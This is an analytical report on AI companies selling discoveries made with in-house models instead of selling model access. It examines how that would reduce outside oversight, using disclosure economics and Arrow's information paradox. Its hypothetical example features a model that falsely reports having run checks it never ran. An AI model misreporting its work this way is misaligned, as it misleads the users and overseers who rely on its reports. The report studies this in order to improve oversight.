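# Oversight of AI companies that sell discoveries instead of access to their models

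## Selling access and selling discoveries

An AI company can earn money from a model by selling access or by selling discoveries. If it sells access, customers use the model themselves through an app or a programming interface. If it sells discoveries, the company runs the model in-house and sells the results, licenses them, takes a royalty or uses them in its own business. The results could be flaws in widely used software, mathematical proofs or candidate drugs.

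The choice matters for oversight, meaning the ability of regulators, researchers, journalists and the public to find out what a model can do and act on what they find. Much of what they know about AI models comes from people outside the companies using them. If a company sold only discoveries, outsiders would see only those discoveries and whatever else the company volunteered or the law made it reveal. This is mostly a prediction for now. As of December 2026, the leading companies still sell access, though they are holding back some stronger models and starting their own research programmes.

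A model is a very large program that gets its abilities from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. A frontier AI company trains models that are among the most capable available. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three dominant builders; their best-known models are Claude, GPT and Gemini. These companies usually sell other businesses access to their models through an API, or application programming interface. The customer's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs in a data centre, and the answer comes back, so the customer never holds a copy of the model. A start-up that makes a medical diagnostics tool will typically buy access this way, because training its own model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Ramzanali and Wheeler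 cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that payments for this kind of access passed $37 billion in 2025, three times the 2024 figure.

Companies also use their models themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use only within the organisation that developed it. A company may do this before releasing a model to the public or without ever releasing it. For example, a model that staff use from March and that the public can buy from June was in internal deployment for three months.

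In that definition, "system" covers the model together with the instructions, databases and tools around it, so a company can sell a model to the public while running it in-house with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Customers' experience would then be a poor guide to what happens inside the company. Internal deployment is also broader than selling discoveries, since it includes a company using an unreleased model only to write code for its own engineers.

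### Five ways to earn from a model

Several arrangements fall between a model that anyone can buy access to and one that nobody outside the company uses. They range roughly from the most visible to the least.

Under **open sale of access**, anyone who pays can send the model almost anything. Anthropic charges by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor-research profile current to November 2026, developers paid $4 per million tokens sent to the model Opus 5.5 and $20 per million received, while Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50.

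**Gated access** limits use to organisations that the company approves. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. (Project Glasswing, which concerns software flaws, is one such programme.) Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but different safeguards, so outsiders can learn a fair amount about Mythos by studying Fable. They could not do this for a gated model with no public counterpart.

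With **finished products**, the company sells a tool built on its model. It chooses the model, writes the hidden instructions and decides which inputs the tool will accept. There is no sharp line between finished products and open access. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the Claude Platform gives customers "direct access to the primitives" for building applications, whereas in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, "the underlying code is abstracted away". Cowork still takes open-ended requests, so a patient user can learn a lot about the underlying model. A tool that takes an insurance claim and returns an approval or a refusal would reveal much less.

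A **share in customers' results** ties the company's income to what the customer makes. Royalties on drugs are the usual proposal. The fee itself doesn't require secrecy, since a customer could run an openly sold model and owe a royalty afterwards. But the result is often worth more while competitors don't know about it, which gives both parties a reason to keep quiet about how they got it. If the company runs the model and hands over only the output, even the customer knows little about how it was produced.

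The final arrangement is the **company's own exploitation of results**, in which the company runs the model and sells, licenses or uses the output. It might patent a compound, trade on a forecast or use the model to build the next one. In the last two cases, the company sells neither access nor the result.

The order is approximate. A finished product with millions of users might well reveal more than a gated model used by fifty organisations that have all signed confidentiality agreements. But who picks the model's tasks does change reliably along the order, from customers under open sale to only the company under own exploitation.

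### How outsiders learn about a model

Open sale gives outsiders six main channels of information. Independent testers choose a set of problems, run the model on all of them and count the successes. At the November prices for Fable 5.1, a test of 500 questions with 2,000 tokens sent and 1,000 received on each would cost $35, though long tasks in which the model works as an agent cost far more. Users report failures that no tester would have thought to look for, because so many people use the model for such different things. Academic researchers vary the inputs systematically and publish their methods, so that others can repeat the work on the same version of the model.

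Journalists can try the model and find people with stories about it. Rival companies buy access and compare the model with their own, and they have a commercial motive to publicise its weaknesses. The documents that a company publishes at release typically describe its own tests of the model's capabilities and possible dangers. These documents are more credible when the model is on sale, because outsiders can check at least some of the claims.

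The table sets the six channels against the five ways to earn. It follows from how each arrangement works; nobody has measured the losses.

| Way to earn | Independent tests | User reports | Academic study | Press | Rivals | Release documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale of access | Open to anyone who pays | Many, from all kinds of user | Others can repeat it | Can try the model and interview users | Can buy and compare | Usual, and partly checkable |
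| Gated access | Approved testers only | Few, often confidential | Needs the company's approval | Interviews only | Usually shut out | Possible, hard to check |
| Finished products | Of the product, not the model | Many, about the product | Only within what the product accepts | Can try the product | Can try the product | Mostly about the product |
| Share in customers' results | Only if the contract allows | A few partners with reasons for silence | Mostly of published results | Announcements and leaks | Announcements and patents | No public release to prompt them |
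| Own exploitation of results | By invitation only | None | Of published results only | Announcements and leaks | Announcements and patents | No public release to prompt them |

Gated access mainly reduces the number of outsiders who can examine a model. A few dozen approved organisations may examine it more expertly than the public would, but they will try fewer unusual things and may not be free to discuss what they find. Finished products keep the number of users high but take away their control over the model's input. Outside scrutiny drops most steeply at the next stage, when the public can no longer query the model in any form.

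Even the top row describes only the model on sale. A company can sell one model and use a better one itself, and customers will learn nothing directly about the better one. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to exist first, and in some cases perhaps only, inside the companies that develop them. They describe internally deployed systems as the ones the research community understands least, and they found no public evidence either way on whether companies apply weaker safety checks to them.

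### One model, two businesses

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January. The model is very good at finding flaws in software and fairly good at mathematics, but on long tasks it sometimes reports having run a check that it never ran.

In the first case, the company sells the model by API from the first day. Within about a week, testers have run the standard tests on it. One group finds that it completes 300 of 500 programming tasks, or 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Programmers begin to complain about the missing checks. Most assume at first that the mistake is their own, but by March there are enough complaints that a university group runs an experiment and finds that the habit gets worse as tasks get longer. A rival mentions this in its advertising. By the end of June, anyone can look up for free the model's price, its scores, how it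 compares with three competitors, the kinds of request it refuses, and its habit of bluffing.

In the second case the company tells nobody that the model exists. Its staff run it on popular software, open mathematical problems and a library of molecules. By the end of June the company has announced 40 serious software flaws, two proofs and a promising compound. The stranger can check some of this, because software makers can confirm that the flaws are real and mathematicians can read the proofs. So the stranger knows that the company has some means of producing difficult results, which a table of test scores might not have shown as well.

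The stranger does not know how often the model fails. Let *n* be the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *q* the share of successes that the company makes public. The expected number of announced results is

*s* = *n* × *p* × *q*.

A tester with API access sets the number of attempts, *n*, and publishes every outcome, and can therefore work out the success rate, *p*. The stranger in the second case sees only *s*, the number of successes the company announces. The same announcement of 40 flaws could come from a model that succeeded in 80 per cent of 100 attempts, with the company announcing half of the successes, or from one that succeeded in 1 per cent of 40,000 attempts, with the company announcing a tenth. The first model would be very useful to an attacker who stole it, while the second would be of little use to anyone without a lot of computing power and a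 staff to sort the output.

Outsiders also don't see the model bluff when a company sells only discoveries. Staff check each result before releasing it, as they should, and discard any for which the model claimed to have run a test that it had not. The released results are sound, but they leave out the evidence about the model's honesty.

When a company announces that it has found security flaws, an outsider can't be sure whether a new model found them, a year-old model with better tools did, or the company's security engineers did most of the work. Announced results show only the minimum that the company as a whole can do. Outsiders can also form theories from patents, remarks by former employees or a sudden large purchase of computing power, but they usually have no way to test those theories.

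### Where the companies stand in December 2026

No leading company has stopped selling access.

Anthropic's figures are unusually detailed because US law requires a company to disclose its finances before it offers shares to the public. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, gives the revenue recorded in the filing as $41 million in 2023, the first year of commercial sales, $386 million in 2024, $4.585 billion in 2025 and $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026. The money came from metered use of the models and from subscriptions, with none from advertising. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that metered use supplied 80 per cent of the half-year total.

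An amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue was about $17 billion, but growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. For the first nine months, Sacra puts metered use at $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of revenue, and subscriptions at $6.9 billion, or 21 per cent. These two categories account for all revenue, leaving no separate line for income from discoveries, and Sacra finds that Anthropic has not established a commercially significant revenue stream from scientific research that it reports separately. However, the split is based on how customers pay, not what they buy. Metered revenue includes the company's own agents as well as plain API calls, so it does not show how far Anthropic has moved from open access towards finished products.

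Ordinary people still buy access to AI models. An individual subscription to Claude costs $20 a month, or $100 to $200 for heavier use. Around 40 million smaller customers brought in 26 per cent of Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September, and some 11,900 larger ones brought in the rest. According to Sacra, OpenAI's ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users and Google's Gemini app has over a billion monthly users. Several Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run.

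People now take the idea that companies might withhold their best models from sale seriously enough that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, rejected the practice in a July 2026 interview. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," he said of advanced AI, and he called the concentration of power "a terrifying thing". OpenAI's *built for broad benefit*, a statement of principle, likewise holds that a small number of institutions should not control most of AI's capability. These are non-binding statements of intent, and they leave plenty of room for delay. In September, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman spoke of far more capable models that were coming soon and asked the public to "take our word for it". The public had little choice but to do so until the models were released.

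*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, the Big Technology newsletter essay that reported Altman's denial, argues that companies may hold back their best models anyway. It says the best strategy depends on the size of a company's lead. A company with a long lead does best to sell access at a high markup. If several companies are level, access becomes cheap and the profit moves to whoever builds the best products. A company with a narrow lead, as the essay says OpenAI and Anthropic have, might prefer to reserve its newest model for its own products, so that competitors have to build theirs on older technology. The essay concedes that this would probably wipe out the company's API revenue just as it prepares to sell shares. It foresees a retreat to finished products, which would still give the public something to test.

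Stix and colleagues also forecast that companies might cut back outside sales for competitive gain, but they start from the value of research labour. Researchers do the scarcest and most valuable work in an AI company. A model that can do that work helps the company build a better model, which does the work better again, so whoever is ahead tends to pull further ahead. The two arguments differ on when companies would cut back, because *Big Technology* treats a long lead as a reason to go on selling, while Stix and colleagues treat a lead as what a company would most want to protect and compound. Their version is more worrying for oversight because the hidden work produces another hidden model.

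Anthropic's plans offer some support for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. This is one commentator's reading of a long document. If he is right, AI research may be the largest area in which the company exploits its own results, alongside the sale of access and partly funded by it.

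Access can also narrow for reasons unrelated to discoveries. Mythos is restricted because of fears of misuse. Policing misuse can also reduce revenue. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Export controls, by which a government limits what companies may supply to buyers in certain countries, could close off whole markets. Companies may also cut off customers because of rivalry, as Anthropic did in mid-2025 to Windsurf, the maker of a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali and Wheeler recount that an Anthropic co-founder said it would be "odd" to go on selling Claude to a company on its way to a competitor. Outsiders often cannot tell which of these motives led a company to keep a model from the public, and a company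 that does so for profit can always say the reason is safety.

Scarce computing power gives an AI company reasons both to limit the access it sells and to keep selling it. Franzen reports that Anthropic has at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. Chips that are serving customers are not available for the company's own research. But the capacity Anthropic has secured comes with large fixed bills. Sacra counts $69.8 billion of commitments falling due in the twelve months after September 2026, against $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Metered use brings in money every day, while a candidate drug may take years to earn anything, if it ever does. A company with bills of that size would therefore find it very hard to stop selling access soon, whatever it might prefer later.

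## Economic theory of selling results and disclosing them

A company with a better model than its rivals can profit from its lead only until they catch up. It can spend that time selling access or keeping the model for its own use. Alex Kantrowitz, who wrote the Big Technology essay, thinks holding the model back makes more sense when the lead is narrow, and selling access when it is long. Economists have not settled that choice for AI, but they have studied for decades how to sell information and when a company will reveal what it knows about itself. Both subjects are relevant to how much outsiders would learn from a company that kept its model to itself.

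### When keeping a model pays

Kantrowitz counts perhaps five to seven companies near the front of AI development, including Chinese makers of open-weight models and well-funded efforts at Google, Meta and SpaceX that are under little pressure to make a profit. Competition among them drives down the price of access, so he expects a company with a narrow lead to earn more by putting its best model into its own products than by selling access to it.

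The leading AI companies' lead looks short. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) puts open and Chinese competitors only a few months behind and notes that they give away the kind of model the leaders sell. In July, Fortune (2026) described Kimi K3, a free model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as a rival to the best American ones. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in June on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), observed that companies recoup much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors arrive and margins shrink.

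A simple inequality shows what the choice depends on. The company does better to keep the model if

*x* × (*L* − *d*) > *a* × *L* × (1 − *c*).

Here *L* is the length of the lead in months, and *a* is the monthly profit from selling access while the lead lasts. Selling access also lets rivals copy the model by distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. The share of the lead that the company loses this way is *c*. The extra monthly profit from being the model's only user is *x*, and *d* is the number of months before exclusive use begins to earn this profit. A company that sells access can use the model too, so *x* includes only the profit that depends on nobody else having the model.

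Suppose access earns $500 million a month, exclusive use earns an extra $800 million, and the company needs four months to get its own business going. The table gives the total over the whole lead, in billions of dollars.

| Lead | Exclusive use | Access, no copying | Access, copying costs 40% of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 9 months | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
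| 12 months | 6.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 24 months | 16.0 | 12.0 | 7.2 |

Without copying, the company should sell if its lead is shorter than about eleven months and keep the model if the lead is longer. Copying lowers this threshold to a little over six months.

Kantrowitz concluded the reverse because he expects the monthly profit from access to depend on the lead, whereas the table holds it fixed. A company two years ahead has no close competitor, so it might earn $1 billion a month from access, or $24 billion in all, which is more than the $16 billion from exclusive use. A company three months ahead competes with similar models and might earn only $100 million a month from access, or $0.3 billion in all. If it already has a popular product to put the model into, *d* might be one month instead of four, and exclusive use would bring in $1.6 billion.

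His argument assumes that the price of access falls quickly as a company's lead narrows, which seems right. It also assumes that the company can turn a new model into profitable products within weeks, which is hard, though less so than it used to be. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said in an interview for Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* that products play a much bigger role at the company than they did a year ago.

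A company can also sell access to an older model and keep the newest for itself, giving up only the premium that customers would have paid for the newest. In the earlier example of a six-month lead without copying, if the older model still earned $350 million of the $500 million a month that the newest would earn, holding back the newest would cost $0.9 billion over the lead, well under the $1.6 billion from exclusive use. But a company six months ahead has an older model that is about as good as its rivals' newest. Competition might cut the older model's earnings to $200 million a month, in which case holding back the newest would cost $1.8 billion and the company should sell access to it. The better choice therefore depends on numbers that only the company knows.

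Exclusive use might also lengthen the lead, through the compounding that worries Stix and colleagues. The left side of the inequality would then be larger than we would estimate by counting product sales.

The case for keeping a model is weakest where it assumes that *x* is large across the economy. The builder of a tool is seldom its best user in every trade. The owner of a shopping centre could run all the shops in it, but usually lets them to people who know about shoes or coffee. Suppose an insurer could make an extra $10 million a year with a model, while an AI company that started its own insurance arm could make only $4 million a year, because it has no licences, claims history or sales staff. Any annual access fee between $4 million and $10 million would leave both companies better off than if the AI company went into insurance. The AI company could make similar deals in thousands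 of trades at once, but could not enter all those trades itself.

The reply from specialisation fails where a discovery loses its value once other people use the model to find it too. A gap in prices between two exchanges might be worth $1 million a year to the one trader who knows of it and almost nothing once twenty do. The reply is also weak in software and AI research, where AI companies are already among the most skilled users. In other fields, customers may be teaching AI companies the skills they lack. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned that businesses are handing AI companies their know-how (Nolan, 2026, *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*). Nadella has a reason to say this, because Microsoft competes for the same customers, but if he is right, *x* will grow over time. For now, the inequality favours keeping a model for a few uses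 much more than leaving the access business.

### Selling what a buyer cannot inspect

A company that keeps its model but does not want to become a chemical manufacturer has to sell what the model finds. Suppose it finds a recipe that would save a manufacturer $50 million. If the company reveals the recipe before a sale, the manufacturer can use it without paying, but if the company keeps it secret, the manufacturer has no way to know that it is worth anything.

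In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow described a fundamental paradox in selling information. The buyer does not know its value until he has it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost". Any one buyer can also destroy the seller's monopoly by copying the information at little or no cost. Arrow argued that without legal protection, the owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information itself, but that it may be worse at exploiting it than others are. A company therefore has a reason to use its own discoveries, but also a reason to sell them when more specialised firms could exploit them better.

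Arrow suggested that a buyer might fall back on the average value of similar information in the past. If a company's earlier recipes saved their buyers $5 million on average, it might be offered $5 million for a new one worth $50 million. A seller of discoveries therefore has a commercial reason to publicise its successes, because a better record raises the price of later discoveries, but no such reason to publicise its failures, which an outsider would need to know about to estimate how reliable the model is.

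Patents are the obvious way around the paradox. A manufacturer can read a patented recipe but may not use it without a licence, so the seller can safely show it. But patents protect some discoveries better than others. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, David Teece, an economist of business strategy, judged that they give considerable protection to new chemical products and simple mechanical inventions, while competitors can often "invent around" other patents at modest cost. He gave the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving planning problems, as an example of knowledge that is almost impossible to protect. By that standard, an AI company could patent and license a drug candidate but would struggle to charge for a theorem. Even a good patent does not cover every use of the information it discloses. Arrow's example was the discovery that a certain metal resists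 heat. Another inventor who then tests chemically related metals is already using that information, but the patent holder could not charge him for it.

Companies also choose what to patent. Anton and Yao (2004), in *Little patents and big secrets*, modelled two manufacturers, one of which has privately found a cheaper way to produce. The innovator decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to reveal, and its competitor then decides whether to copy what it can see and risk paying damages. The innovator patents small inventions and reveals them fully, and the competitor does not copy them because the gain is not worth the legal risk. With larger inventions, the innovator patents part and hides part, and the competitor copies what is revealed and pays the expected damages, in effect as a licence fee. When legal protection is weak, the innovator relies mainly on secrecy for the largest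 inventions. Surveys of US firms fit this fairly well, since managers rate secrecy above patents as a way to profit from inventions. An outsider who judged an AI company by its patents might therefore learn more about its minor discoveries than its major ones.

A seller with no legal protection can still get paid. In *Expropriation and inventions*, Anton and Yao (1994) analysed an inventor who faces two competing buyers. They call this their "blackmail" model in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (2005). The inventor tells one of the buyers the idea. Suppose the idea is worth $100 million to a firm that has it alone and $30 million to each firm if both have it. If the informed firm refused to pay, the inventor could go to its competitor, which would pay for a share of the market. To keep its monopoly, the informed firm offers about $30 million and still clears about $70 million.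 The payment depends on the profits the idea brings in, so someone with a worthless idea gains nothing by trying the same thing.

Threatening to tell the buyer's competitor about a manufacturing method would be ordinary commerce, but the same threat about a software flaw would look very like extortion, and a company that depends on public trust could hardly make it. The economic model also works only if the deal stays confidential, because a buyer who pays for exclusivity does not want the seller to announce what it found.

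A seller can avoid the threat by demonstrating a discovery without revealing it. For example, the seller can take control of a test computer in front of the buyer without explaining which flaw it used, or have an independent laboratory test a coded sample of a compound. When the buyer can judge an idea's worth only by seeing it, the seller can reveal part of it. *The sale of ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models a seller who gives away part of an idea to signal how much more they know, and a buyer who pays for the remainder.

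The more money a seller can stake, meaning the amount it could pay the buyer if the idea failed, the less it has to give away. Suppose success in a market is worth $100 million, two competing buyers each have a 20 per cent chance of success on their own, and the seller's full knowledge would raise a buyer's chance to 60 per cent. In Anton and Yao's model, a seller with nothing to stake has to reveal everything and earns nothing. If it can stake $5 million, it reveals enough to raise the buyers' chance to 50 per cent and sells the rest for $10 million. With a stake of $10 million, it can stop at 40 per cent and earn $20 million. As the stake approaches $20 million, the free disclosure shrinks almost to nothing. Large AI companies can stake far more than the typical lone inventor, so they would have little need to disclose for this reason.

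Anton and Yao found that when the law protects only part of a discovery, a seller earns more by selling the protected part first and the rest later than by selling both together. In biotechnology, the protected part might be a patented host cell and the unprotected part might be the method of using it in production. The seller can use money from the first sale as its stake in the second, so again it has to reveal less.

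Sellers often waive confidentiality agreements, even though these seem to solve the problem more directly by letting a seller sue a buyer who uses an idea without paying. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting skeptical buyers*, attribute this to buyers' doubts, since a firm that suspects the idea is worthless may not want to accept legal restrictions in order to hear it. A famous AI company would face less doubt and could probably insist on an agreement, which would also stop the buyer from telling anyone else what it had seen.

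Even a seller who overcomes Arrow's paradox may earn little. Teece argues that an invention almost always needs complementary assets, such as factories, marketing and after-sales support, to make money, and that whoever owns scarce ones can take much of the profit. The British firm EMI introduced its CAT scanner, a major advance in radiology, to the United States in 1973. EMI lost its lead to later entrants within six years and had left the business by the eighth.

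Teece's advice depends on how easily others can copy the invention and how specialised the other assets needed to bring it to market are. A company can license an invention that is well protected and needs only ordinary assets. Universal Oil Products, a research firm that developed refining processes for the petroleum industry, did this for years and may be the nearest precedent for an AI company that sells discoveries. If the assets are specialised, the inventor may be wiser to build or buy them. This suggests that an AI company would license its drug discoveries or take royalties on them, because established firms run the trials and have the sales channels, and would use its software discoveries itself, because it already has the engineers and the customers.

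Teece also describes a way to sell results repeatedly without giving up their source. Many petrochemical processes need a proprietary catalyst. The licensor makes customers agree not to analyse it, and they could not learn how to make it from an analysis anyway. Customers get a working plant but still depend on the licensor for the catalyst. A company that sold a stream of discoveries from an unreleased model would be in much the same position, because its customers could vouch for every discovery without being able to describe how it was made.

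### When a company reveals what its model can do

A company that sells a discovery tells a few buyers about it. Whether the company also tells the public how capable its model is depends on how people interpret its silence.

Suppose a model's ability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows the number. Outsiders value the company at their best guess of the number, and the company wants that value to be high. It can say nothing or publish the number, and anyone can check what it publishes.

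If every company stayed silent, outsiders would guess that each model was at 50. A company with a model at 80 would then gain by publishing, and so would every other company above 50. Once those companies published, outsiders would know that a silent company's model was between 0 and 50 and would guess 25. Companies between 25 and 50 would then gain by publishing, the guess would fall to 12.5, and the process would continue. If every company below some threshold *T* stayed silent, outsiders would guess *T*/2, and a company just under *T* could nearly double its value by publishing, so only *T* = 0 is stable. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each proved this result, called unravelling, in 1981. If it held for AI companies, nobody would need to force them to disclose anything.

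Everyday scepticism works the same way. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart that favours one furnace. A sensible buyer wonders which charts he chose not to show.

The proof assumes that readers are suspicious enough of silence, but people in laboratory experiments often are not. It also assumes that outsiders are sure the company has something to report. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which a company may have no information and cannot prove that it has none. If half of all companies have never measured their model's ability, those that have will publish only results above about 41, because companies with lower results can pass for ones that never ran the test. A company that keeps its model in-house can plausibly say that it has not tested for a given dangerous ability, and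 it might prefer not to test. A company that sells access can rely less on this excuse, because its customers can run the test themselves.

Disclosure also has to be free. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 what happens when it is not. Let the disclosure cost be *k*, in the same units as ability. A company at *T* is indifferent between speaking and silence when

*T* − *k* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*k*.

If publishing costs 10, companies worth more than 20 publish and the rest stay silent. Outsiders value a silent company at 10, which is what a company worth 20 would have left after paying to publish. If publishing costs 30, only companies worth more than 60 publish. At a cost of 50 or more, no company publishes, because even one worth 100 would be left with no more than the average value of 50. Suijs (1999) works through the same example on a scale from 0 to 1 in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary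 Disclosure Model with an Opponent*.

The companies would often be better off if none of them disclosed. Outsiders guess correctly on average whether or not companies disclose, so companies as a group gain nothing from the money they spend on disclosure. If disclosure costs 10 points, four in five companies disclose, and the average loss across all companies is 8 points. Smith points out that a company would therefore like to commit in advance never to disclose. The public interest may differ, because part of the cost to a company can benefit someone else, such as a rival who learns from what it publishes.

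### How the strongest can become the silent ones

In Verrecchia's model, silence is a sign of weakness because disclosure costs every company the same amount, as a fixed auditor's fee would. But much of the harm an AI company fears from disclosure probably grows with its model's ability. Ronald Dye's 1986 paper *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. News of a very strong model could do this by bringing export controls, demands from the security services, attempts at theft and a rush by rivals to repeat the work, while news of a mediocre model would hardly qualify.

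If disclosure still costs 10 for any model with an ability up to 80, but each point above 80 adds 5, it costs 35 at an ability of 85 and 85 at an ability of 95. A company that publishes is then left with 50 if its model's ability is 85, and only 10 if it is 95.

Companies below 48 and above 88 stay silent, while those in between publish. The silent group has an average of 38, because it contains 48 points' worth of weak companies with an average of 24 and 12 points' worth of strong ones with an average of 94. A company at 48 would have 38 left after paying 10 to publish, and a company at 88 would have 38 left after paying 50, so both are indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Every other company has made the better choice.

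With the flat cost of 10, only the bottom fifth of companies stayed silent. With the rising cost, three-fifths do, because the strong companies raise the average value of the silent group, which gives more weak companies a reason to stay silent too. Outsiders know that some silent companies are very strong but cannot tell which, so they value the most capable models in the field at 38 out of 100. How steeply the cost rises for actual AI companies is unknown, and a gentler rise could leave the strongest with good reason to disclose.

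Alfred Wagenhofer found a similar pattern in 1990 by adding an opponent, such as a competitor, who takes a harmful action if it believes the company is worth more than a certain amount. The opponent could also be a regulator. Suijs explains that strong companies can hide from the opponent only if weak ones also stay silent, because otherwise silence would reveal which companies are strong. Full disclosure is always a possible outcome in Wagenhofer's model. Suijs added a fixed cost of publishing and found that full disclosure then never happens and total silence sometimes does. On the scale used here, suppose publishing costs 10, the opponent acts against any company it values above 55, and the action costs the company 40. If every company is silent, the opponent values each at 50 and does not act. Even a company worth 100 gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 50 after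 both costs.

In another outcome of Suijs's model, which a regulator might find more useful, the opponent acts against silent companies, so weak companies pay to prove that they are weak. If the opponent acts against companies above 40, and its action costs a company at least 60, there is an outcome in which only companies between 40 and 60 stay silent. Those below 40 publish to escape the opponent, and those above 60 publish because silence no longer protects them. A regulator who treated a silent AI company as if it had a dangerous model would be aiming for this outcome. This would work only if the company could prove that its model was not dangerous and the regulator was willing to act on silence.

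Rivals complicate the decision to disclose, because news of a strong model can lead them to invest less or more. Smith says the deciding question is whether good news for the firm is good or bad news for its competitors. If a company shows that its costs are far below its rivals', they may cut back, which gives the company a good reason to publicize its costs. Ford published a good deal about its moving assembly line, and Anton and Yao suggest that it may have done so partly to show competitors how cheaply it could build cars. But rivals may invest more if they learn that something they had thought impossible can be done. An announcement that a model can design working enzymes could have either effect. A company that feared spurring its rivals to invest would prefer to announce the enzyme and leave the method vague.

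### Advertising the model or only the result

A company that sells access has to advertise its model. Customers choose between models on ability, reliability and price, so publishing information about the model brings in sales as well as creating costs. If those sales are worth as much as the disclosure cost, the net cost is zero and unravelling starts again. Even in the example with steep costs, where a company at 95 gets 10 from disclosing and 38 from staying silent, it would disclose if doing so brought in sales worth more than 28. Secrecy is also worth less to a company that sells access, because customers will soon discover much of what it left out.

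A company that sells discoveries needs to advertise only the discoveries. The buyer of a compound wants to know whether it binds to its target, and doesn't much care whether the model that found it also writes good software or invents citations. Publishing the model's abilities would incur the full disclosure cost and bring in hardly any sales. The company's claims about the model would also be harder to believe, because outsiders cannot check claims about a model they cannot run. The proof of unravelling assumes that they can check what a company says. To make its claims checkable, the company would have to pay an auditor or give an evaluator access, which would raise the disclosure cost further.

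Other people still want to know about the model, most importantly investors, because the mechanism depends on the company wanting a high valuation. If a company gains only a fraction *w* of each point that outsiders add to its value, its threshold for publishing rises from 2*k* to 2*k*/*w*. With a cost *k* of 10, the threshold is 20 for a company that feels the full effect of its valuation and 40 for one that feels half of it. In late 2026 the leading companies need outsiders' money badly, as Anthropic's share offering shows, so *w* is probably high. A company that financed itself from its own discoveries would need investors less and could leave them to guess about its model. It could also tell large investors privately, under a confidentiality agreement, without informing the public.

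Recruiting also gives a company a reason to disclose its models, since good researchers want to work with the best ones and would be harder to hire if it never mentioned its own. But the researchers it most wants already know people inside, and they can learn more from an interview than from a press release. Outsiders probably learn more when researchers leave the company than when it hires them. Arrow listed staff moving between firms as one of the ways that information spreads, and he thought that legal rights could only partly prevent it.

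Scientific prestige is the pressure to disclose that a seller of discoveries would find hardest to resist, particularly in mathematics, where a result brings its finder little benefit unless other people can read it. A company that has proved a famous conjecture will want everyone to know that its model did it. Colleagues will ask how, and some of the answer will become public. But the company doesn't need to say how many attempts the model made, because colleagues will admire the proof just as much if it took ten million.

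## Experiments on disclosure, buyers and auditors

Unravelling depends on outsiders treating silence as bad news. Economists have tested whether people do this. They have also tested whether customers who notice bad work, or inspectors who report it, can remedy a company's silence. Their evidence comes from laboratory games and several hundred Indian factories, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy.

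### Do people distrust silence enough?

In real markets, a company may stay silent because disclosure is costly or because outsiders can't be sure that it has anything to report. Experimenters can remove both reasons in a laboratory, so if players still hide bad news, the cause must be how people think about silence.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple game in which a sender has private information and a receiver has to act without it unless the sender discloses it. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Receivers also acted on their beliefs, but many weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback.

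Hiding bad news can be a sender's best choice when receivers are not skeptical enough of silence. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 1 to 5. The sender earns more if the receiver guesses high, and the receiver earns more by guessing accurately. If receivers guess 2.5 when they hear nothing, a sender does better to stay silent with a 1 or 2 and to disclose a 3 or more. The hidden numbers then average 1.5 if each is equally likely, so receivers guess a full point too high on average.

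Unsuspicious outsiders also change the thresholds in Verrecchia's model. On the earlier scale of ability from 0 to 100, let a share *u* of outsiders value every silent company at the overall average of 50. The rest correctly work out that silent companies average *T*/2. With a disclosure cost of *k*, a company at the threshold is indifferent between speaking and silence when

*T* − *k* = 50*u* + (1 − *u*) × *T*/2, so *T* = (100*u* + 2*k*)/(1 + *u*).

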